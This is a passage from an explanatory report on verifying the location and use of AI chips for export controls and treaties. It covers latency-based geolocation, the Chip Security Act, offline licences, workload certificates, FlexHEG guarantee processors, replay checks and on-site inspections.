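If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of that server. Southern China is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, however good the connection. The chip's owner can make it look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer than it is.

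Light travels more slowly in optical fibre, at around 200 km per millisecond, and cables rarely run straight. A cautious verifier would still assume 300 km per millisecond, because a determined owner could send the signal by radio for part of the way.

The method is coarse. A circle with a radius of 600 km around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra, so a single reading can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia. If network congestion delays the same chip's reply to 20 milliseconds, the radius grows to 3,000 km and the circle includes southern China, so the check can no longer rule out that the chip has moved there, even though it hasn't. Using more servers in more places would narrow the possible area, since the chip must lie inside every circle.

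*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argued that locating chips by timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

A timed reply shows where a particular chip is only if no other device could have sent it. In the version that Transformer describes, the chip replies with its identity, authenticated by a secret key. An owner who extracted that key, as TEE.fail did with processors' attestation keys, could put a copy on a cheap computer beside the server in Singapore and move the GPU anywhere.

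Signing also takes time, and each millisecond adds 150 km to the radius of the circle. If a GPU took 50 milliseconds to sign, the server could tell only that the chip was within 7,500 km, even if it was next door. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but then an owner who found a way to make the GPU sign in 5 milliseconds could use the other 45 to hide 6,750 km of distance. A chip designer would therefore want the chip to reply very quickly, with little variation in the time it takes.

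There may be an easier way to cheat that doesn't require compromising the key. Suppose the service times replies from the host computer and separately asks the GPU for its daily attestation. The owner could keep an ordinary server in Singapore that answers the timed messages and forwards the attestation request to the GPU in Shenzhen. The delay in forwarding wouldn't reveal the GPU's location, because the service doesn't time the attestation. The combined record would wrongly place the GPU in Singapore, even though the timing is accurate and the signature is genuine.

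This weakness is hypothetical, since Nvidia has not published its method and may already guard against it. But it is the same sort of weakness as in the bank modules, and a certificate for the GPU's security block would not reveal it. Timing the signed reply itself would fix it.

### How useful and how expensive

The most recent detailed assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In it, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compare methods of checking a chip's location on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They favour timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up leads. They think this combination is more robust than other electronic location methods, inspections by video or post, and inventory-management tools. Much of what Fleet Intelligence does falls into the last category.

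They conclude that the system is affordable but not trivially cheap, and they expect timed messages to cost less than inspections and to scale better as the number of chips grows. Transformer mentions earlier, more optimistic research suggesting that the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars to roll out. Both estimates can be right, because the full system also requires people to run the servers, keep track of where each chip should be and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

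CSET supports location checks with reservations. It says they would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. One difficulty is that a smuggled chip may stop responding, but so does a chip that has broken down, lost its connection or gone into storage. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips stopped responding for innocent reasons each year, an inspector would have to tell about three new cases a day apart from smuggled chips.

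Under the proposal, a third party certified by BIS would also run the servers that send the messages and collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has such a conflict in Fleet Intelligence, because it sells the chips and runs the service that checks the evidence. A certified operator would deal with that conflict, but BIS would be certifying only the operator, and somebody would still have to evaluate the chip and its commands.

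If the location reports were reliable, they could also benefit honest buyers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government worried about smuggling through third countries might keep allowing sales to those countries if it could see where the chips ended up. On 17 November, however, the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard.

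Location reports can also support compute verification. A register showing where every known chip was, and which had stopped reporting, would help a verifier look for the undeclared data centres that signed counts miss. The register would not show who was using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPUs will correctly report that they are in Malaysia. The US therefore has separate rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November.

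### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The same month, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Infobae reports that Nvidia has called the diversion found by authorities and the media "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing computing capacity. CSET says diversion is indisputably happening but nobody knows how much.

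Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of the law's enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The definition is broad enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and its list of examples includes periodic on-site audits. Commerce would choose among them.

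Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations, and timed signals as options. "Attestation" here means a company's formal declaration, which involves no cryptography and relies on the company's honesty. Two governments could therefore both say they require attestation even if one had a signature from a chip and the other had a letter from the chip's owner.

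The mechanism must enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", though only as far as practicable with techniques available when the law takes effect. The provisions Rehman quotes do not require a laboratory to test the mechanism or certify its interface. Congress could add this requirement elsewhere in the final text, and Commerce could probably write it into its rules, since it is hard to call a mechanism reliable if nobody has tried to defeat it.

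Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that the "periodic" inspections in the text need not be random, and an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors come.

Supporters of the bill respond to fears of backdoors by pointing to its limits. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, part of a campaign for the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill requires no mechanism that would hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. The bill would help the government find a diverted chip but would not give anyone a way to turn it off. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to run.

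The bill's chances improved on 3 December, when Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports Scott's agreement in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources. They also said that House and Senate leaders had already approved and that the text had changed little. When she wrote, Congress had not yet released the final text of this year's defence bill or voted on it.

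At least a basic version of the bill's tracking requirements seems feasible. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and it now plans to make some customers use it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, they said "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Foster also has an interest in the bill's success, so his account alone is weak evidence.

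A better objection is that the service is untested. Running it on a hundred thousand GPUs whose owners want it to work can show that the software is stable, but not what happens when an owner tries to defeat it. During the year that the bill allows, the Commerce Department could test this by giving a team of attackers some GPUs, the host computers and control of the network, and asking them to make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

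## Licences, meters and workload certificates proposed for AI training

Nvidia's GPUs can sign a statement about their firmware, but not about how much work they have done or what the work was for. Researchers have published designs that would fill this gap. Offline licensing limits how much work a chip may do. Workload certificates record what kind of work it did. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) add a second processor that checks the work against rules, which the parties to an agreement can later update.

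The designers mostly describe procedures without specifying the exact commands. But each procedure implies a set of requests that the chip's owner can make, and a rule that must hold regardless of their order. An evaluator can therefore look for sequences of requests that break the rule before a manufacturer sells any chips.

### Offline licences

An offline licence is a signed message that lets a particular chip do a stated amount of work without contacting the issuer. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out the simplest version he could, as a firmware update that might also work on chips already in use. Each licence is a small file containing:

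- the number of clock cycles it allows
- the ID of the chip it is for
- a licence number
- the regulator's signature

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. On a chip running at an illustrative 1.5 billion cycles a second, it would last 7.7 days.

When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence. It checks that the licence's device ID matches its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key in the firmware. If the licence passes, the chip records its number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs, and when it reaches zero, the chip stops until it has another licence.

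Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to hours of use. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a meter could track, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers and energy. They also mention a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, under which customers must buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

The owner of a licensed chip can do about six things:

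- read the device ID, so that he can request a licence
- submit a licence
- run work
- ask for a signed statement of the firmware version and the licences used
- install new firmware
- switch the chip off and on

The rule is that the chip never does more work than the regulator has licensed for it.

The commands need to be checked together, as switching the chip off shows. In Petrie's design, the chip loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off. An honest owner could lose several days of use, but a dishonest one gains nothing by restarting. The record of used licences must survive, though, or a restart would make an old licence valid again. Ordinary flash memory is too easy to rewrite to hold this record, and signing the record doesn't help, because an earlier copy also has a valid signature.

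Petrie prefers fuses, bits that a chip can burn once and never restore. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip burned one fuse for each 7.7-day licence, 100 fuses would last about two years. Larger licences would make the fuses last longer, but would also let a chip run for longer after the regulator stopped issuing them. A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a random number at every start, but it would then have to wait for the regulator to sign it.

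Old firmware is a problem here, as it was for the ProtectServer, because secure boot would also accept signed versions from before licensing existed. The chip therefore needs a minimum version number that can only go up. Petrie wants the chip to attest that this number has gone up, because installing the new version isn't enough. He also warns that if one signed release has a flaw, owners could exploit it indefinitely on chips that still accept that release.

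An advantage of licences over signed counts is that the owner gains nothing by withholding a report, because the regulator knows how many cycles it has issued and the work done can't exceed that total. The owner could still save up licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue new licences, they ask for proof that the owner has used the old ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a secure clock on the chip, so that licences can expire on a date.

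Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He mainly wanted to stop attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes periodic authorisation for a similar reason, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and does not claim that it would be perfectly secure.

### Workload certificates

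A licence that counts cycles can't distinguish training a new model from answering customers' questions with an old one. A *workload certificate* can, at least in principle. It is a signed record, backed by the hardware, of what kind of job ran on a set of chips. Baker and colleagues outline how it might work:

1. The owner loads a job and declares whether it is training or *inference*, which means running a finished model. He also declares where the chips will hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its data.
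2. The chips' system software, which secure boot protects, compares the declaration with the code and with what happens as the job runs.
3. The software checks whether the model meets any other rules, such as passing a safety test.
4. The software signs a certificate.
5. The verifier asks the chips how many certificates they have produced, to find out whether any are missing.

The owner's commands declare and load a job, run it, obtain the certificate, report the number of certificates and update the software. Together they must ensure that every large job produces a certificate, that the certificate is true, and that the verifier can tell if one is missing.

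Checking the declaration is the hardest part. Baker and colleagues point out that a cluster can generate training data internally, and that its owner could encode a trained model in harmless-looking output. The software therefore can't rely on the cluster's input and output alone and has to examine what happens inside. For example, chips that are training a model repeatedly combine their changes to its weights, so the declared weights should be involved in those exchanges. Baker and colleagues list seeing through disguised workloads among the open research challenges.

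Existing classifiers aren't accurate enough to settle whether a workload is AI training. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that some identify training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres. At that rate, about 50 of every 1,000 honest jobs would be misclassified. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work.

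Missing certificates are easier to deal with. A chip can store a count of certificates that only ever increases, and sign the count with a nonce from the verifier. Baker and colleagues include certificates still in production in the count, so leaving a job unfinished doesn't hide it. Each certificate could also state an amount of computing, so that the verifier can check that the amounts add up to everything the chips could have done. Certificates could also be combined with licensing, so that a chip slows down unless the verifier confirms receiving the latest certificate.

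All of this assumes that every chip in a cluster runs the required software. If some don't, the others could exchange data with them without a record. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip check its neighbours' credentials before working with them, or that the main processor list every member of the cluster in the certificate.

A limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software, according to Baker and colleagues. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were working on credible records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software first loaded, and a temporary key signs the code and data that follow. Petrie and Aarne note that this approach makes a record hard to falsify but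 doesn't stop a developer from running other software that produces no record.

### FlexHEG

The FlexHEG design moves the checking to a separate *guarantee processor*, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip. In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect and block them. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the inside of the AI chip, which is complicated and usually secret. The guarantee processor can be small, and its designers can publish how it works. It could sign a statement that a job met a rule without revealing anything else about the job.

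Petrie and Aarne describe how the chips would form a cluster:

1. The owner declares which devices will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices on the list, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for permission.
3. Each one creates a temporary key and sends it, encrypted, to the approved devices only.
4. The devices encrypt everything they exchange, so a device that isn't on the list can't read the data.

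If an outside authority must approve the list, that authority also learns the size of every cluster before work starts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would use about 3 percent of the H100's computing power.

The owner can declare a cluster, submit a job, request a certificate and install an update to the rules. A job can run or receive a certificate only if it complies with rules that the required parties have approved.

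Updates make this hard to guarantee. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor to accept an update only if enough of the named parties have authorised it, and they allow an update to change who must approve later ones. Suppose five governments sign a treaty and four must approve any update. They approve one that lowers the requirement to two, perhaps to fix urgent faults quickly. Two governments can then remove the limit on training compute, and every update will have had the signatures it needed. Whether this breaks the policy depends on whether the four-government requirement was meant to be permanent, and somebody has to decide that before a proof tool can check the policy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making the interval between updates programmable too, so a complete analysis would have to cover changes to that setting.

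Petrie and Aarne also suggest letting developers use the hardware only through a limited set of functions, which would make their computing jobs much easier to check. This would make FlexHEG more like Miniboot, which has a small command set, though developers might find it restrictive.

FlexHEG is still mostly a proposal. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that relies on detailed measurements of a chip's power use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the devices conceptual and recommends developing offline licences in parallel. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Building it into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would replace others in frontier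 AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

Ansari's 2026 assessment of 20 hardware mechanisms is less optimistic than the early proposals. It classes on-chip compute meters as plausible but lacking working prototypes, and concludes that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature.

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter. A designer could spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, which gives redundancy but leaves each block exposed. A single guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect, but the meter then depends entirely on that processor, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to use the performance counters that chips already have. Ansari considers this the weakest against a dishonest owner, because manufacturers designed the counters for debugging. O'Gara and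 colleagues point out that users can reset them, which is unacceptable in a meter for a verifier.

### What a certificate would cover

The table assumes a generous certification boundary that includes the meter and the software that reports its readings.

| Design | A device certificate could cover | Interface assurance must add | Neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licences | The signature check, device ID, meter, record of used licences and minimum firmware version | No sequence of licences, restarts and updates yields more work than the regulator allowed | Chips that never received the licensing firmware |
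| Workload certificates | The signing key, secure boot and the stored count of certificates | Every large job yields a true certificate, and a missing one is noticeable | Chips without the required software |
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor, encryption and enclosure | No sequence of cluster requests and rule changes lets an unapproved job run | AI chips without a guarantee processor |

The last column describes a serious limitation. A study that Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. A little under 1 percent of those GPUs would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, and a perfect certificate for all the other chips would provide no information about the ones used in that run.

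### A run of 10^26 operations

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. Assume that it achieves 40 percent of this in practice. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

so a run of 10^26 operations needs

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Now suppose that a data centre has 32,000 H100s with perfect meters, and that its owner submits every report. Each chip signs a count of 3.1 × 10^21. The verifier knows that the data centre performed about 10^26 operations but not whether any model went over the limit, because all of the following produce identical reports:

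| What the chips did | Operations in each run |
|---|---|
| One run on all 32,000 chips | 10^26 |
| Four runs on 8,000 chips each | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 32 runs on 1,000 chips each | 3.1 × 10^24 |

To tell these apart, the verifier needs reports that show which chips worked together. FlexHEG's list of approved devices would provide this information. If every chip's report identifies its cluster, and chips outside the cluster can't read its data, the verifier can add up the reports from that cluster.

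The reports also have to link jobs over time. A developer might train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, save it, and continue months later with another 5 × 10^25 on different chips. Each certificate therefore has to identify the model that the job started from and the one it produced. The verifier can then calculate

total for the new model = operations in this job + total for the starting model.

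These totals are counted per model, so adding them together would count shared work twice. If training a starting model took 8 × 10^25 operations, and two models built from it each add 10^25, each has a total of 9 × 10^25. Those totals sum to 1.8 × 10^26, but the chips performed only 10^26 operations.

The definition of an "operation" also matters. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's speed for 8-bit integers as 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, about twice the figure used above. At the same 40 percent use, a run with 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10^26 operations on about 16,000 chips. The rule has to define which operations count, and the meter has to distinguish them.

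Licences based on clock cycles avoid that problem but set a looser limit on the number of operations. If a regulator licensed 32,000 chips for 90 days, the chips could perform up to 2.5 × 10^26 operations at full speed. The regulator could not tell from the licences alone whether the owner had stayed below 10^26.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

Several weaknesses in bank modules have counterparts in these proposals. The Visa module gave the same type to two keys with different uses, and Bond used this to compute PINs. The labels "training" and "inference" could cause similar trouble, because a single project can involve both. If one cluster runs a model to generate text and another trains on that text, the rules have to specify whether the first cluster's work counts towards the new model. Otherwise the total could be too low even when the jobs are labelled correctly.

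CCA failed to bind the two halves of a key together, and reports from 32,000 chips also need to be bound together. A cluster certificate could do this with one signature over the list of member chips and their counts, much as a key block binds the halves of a key.

Old modes are a problem in both fields. The AI counterpart of CCA's replicate keys is signed firmware from before the rules existed.

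Inspectors' questions could also reveal an operator's secrets, much as repeated PIN checks revealed a PIN. A four-digit PIN contains about 13 bits, whereas a model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10^13, so nobody could copy the model through "pass" or "fail" answers. Those answers could still reveal smaller secrets, such as the model's size or whether its training data included a particular document. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information each test returns, and the total over all tests would need a limit too.

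The comparison is weaker in other respects. A bank's module mainly has to keep secrets, and once a thief learns a PIN, the bank can't make that PIN secret again. A verifier needs reports that are true and complete, and may still find evidence against a false report months after receiving it.

The command set could also be much smaller than a bank module's, though this is more plausible for licences than for FlexHEG. FlexHEG's guarantee processor has to run general-purpose programs so that governments can change the rules, and each new set of rules needs another check.

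The adversary may be much stronger than a bank's insider, who couldn't order IBM to sign false firmware. A state might pressure a manufacturer in its own territory or steal the manufacturer's signing key. Petrie suggests having several regulators sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. The firmware needs similar protection, because whoever can sign new firmware can remove the licence check.

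Scale also makes interface flaws more important than they were for a bank. If a skilled team needs a day to physically break into one chip, breaking into 32,000 would take 88 years. But if the flaw is in the commands, the owner can send the same commands to every chip at once.

### The case for certifying the device first

Device certification is still useful. The rules governing a chip's commands won't help if its owner can read the signing key, change the device ID or restore used licences. A proof about the interface assumes the owner can't do these things, and a laboratory can test that assumption.

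Outsiders sometimes have to guess whether a chip has these protections. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has the features most important for offline licensing, but he couldn't tell how much secure memory was free to record used licences. An evaluation could determine this. Petrie and Aarne suggest evaluating the guarantee processor through a process similar to FIPS 140-3.

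A laboratory testing AI chips could also find many weaknesses. Baker and colleagues report that leading AI chips lack a dedicated security region, and that Nvidia's GPUs rely instead on a processor that also has other duties. Hardware security academics told them that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. However, Petrie and Aarne say that the security code on some of Nvidia's small control processors appears to be formally verified.

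Protection against tampering may not need to be perfect. Ansari argues that the appropriate standard is tamper evidence, comparable to what nuclear inspectors rely on. Petrie and Aarne agree that this is enough for verifying past work, provided nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. If the chip must also enforce a future limit, they want an enclosure that disables it when someone breaks in, because an inspector's findings would not deter an owner who has left the treaty.

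Tamper evidence works well with random inspections. If an owner has opened 1 percent of 32,000 enclosures and an inspector examines 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 95 percent. That figure assumes the inspector recognises the damage, so somebody first has to test the seals against a capable attacker, and certification is a sensible way to do that.

A government might reasonably ask for FIPS 140 Level 4, the highest existing certification level. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with that rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and said that nobody had publicly broken them. They still thought a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they could not estimate what that would cost per device.

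### Evidence from outside the chip

A verifier can also check the owner's claims without trusting the AI chips' own reports. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several ways to do this. Trusted execution environments are fast but require trust in the vendor. If several providers run the same job and a referee settles disagreements, only one provider has to be honest. Replaying parts of a training run takes little compute but gives only a statistical guarantee. Cryptographic proofs of the computation require no trust in hardware but take a lot of compute to produce.

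#### Re-running part of the work

In a replay, the developer declares its code and data and saves copies of the model during training. The verifier randomly picks some of the intervals between copies, repeats the training for those intervals, and checks that the results approximately match the saved copies.

If a training run of 10^26 operations is divided into 1,000 equal intervals, repeating ten of them takes 10^24 operations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do this in about 29 days. If the developer had falsified 200 of the intervals, the verifier would have an 89 percent chance of picking at least one falsified interval. If it had falsified only ten, the chance would be about 10 percent.

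A verifier that picks a false interval may not recognise it as false. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might construct convincing results for training that never happened, and it isn't clear which extra checks would rule this out. The verifier also needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Replay checks only the work the developer declared. Scher and Thiergart propose looking for undeclared work by accounting for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or 3.6 million chip-days, and the verifier has confirmed jobs that used 1 million. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, so it would not fit in the remaining 2.6 million. At 55 percent, the same run takes only 2.1 million and would fit. The conclusion depends on how efficiently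 the owner could have used the chips, so a cautious verifier would assume a high figure.

#### Limiting the connections

Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

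If each group can send 1 megabyte a second, it can send about 250,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, but would need 23 days to send one full update to a model with a trillion weights, at 2 bytes each. A group working alone would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations.

The verifier has to inspect the cables and network equipment but doesn't need to see any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to make limits on clusters less effective, so the parties would have to review the speed limit regularly. The limit also rules out legitimate large-scale training on those chips.

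#### Inspectors and sensors

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras without waiting for new hardware, because greater physical access, which governments would have to grant, can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors would find the chips, starting from factories and declared data centres, and then keep track of them, because searching for secret data centres later may be difficult.

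Baker and colleagues also propose devices that monitor the chips from outside. A network tap could record samples of the data passing between servers, and a power meter could show whether the chips were doing more computation than the declared jobs required. Recording all the data on a 100-gigabyte-a-second connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to sample the data or analyse it immediately. Power meters produce far less data, but Ansari found no published study of how often other heavy computing would be mistaken for AI training based on their readings.

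These devices also need certification. The owner will worry that a network tap could steal a model, and the verifier will worry that the owner has altered the tap. The tap needs an interface too, so that someone can configure it and read its results. But a tap can be much simpler than an AI chip, both sides can examine its design, and the verifier can obtain one from a supplier it trusts.

A separate device is also easier to replace if it turns out to have a flaw. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the flaw were in a tap or a power meter, the AI chips could stay in place.
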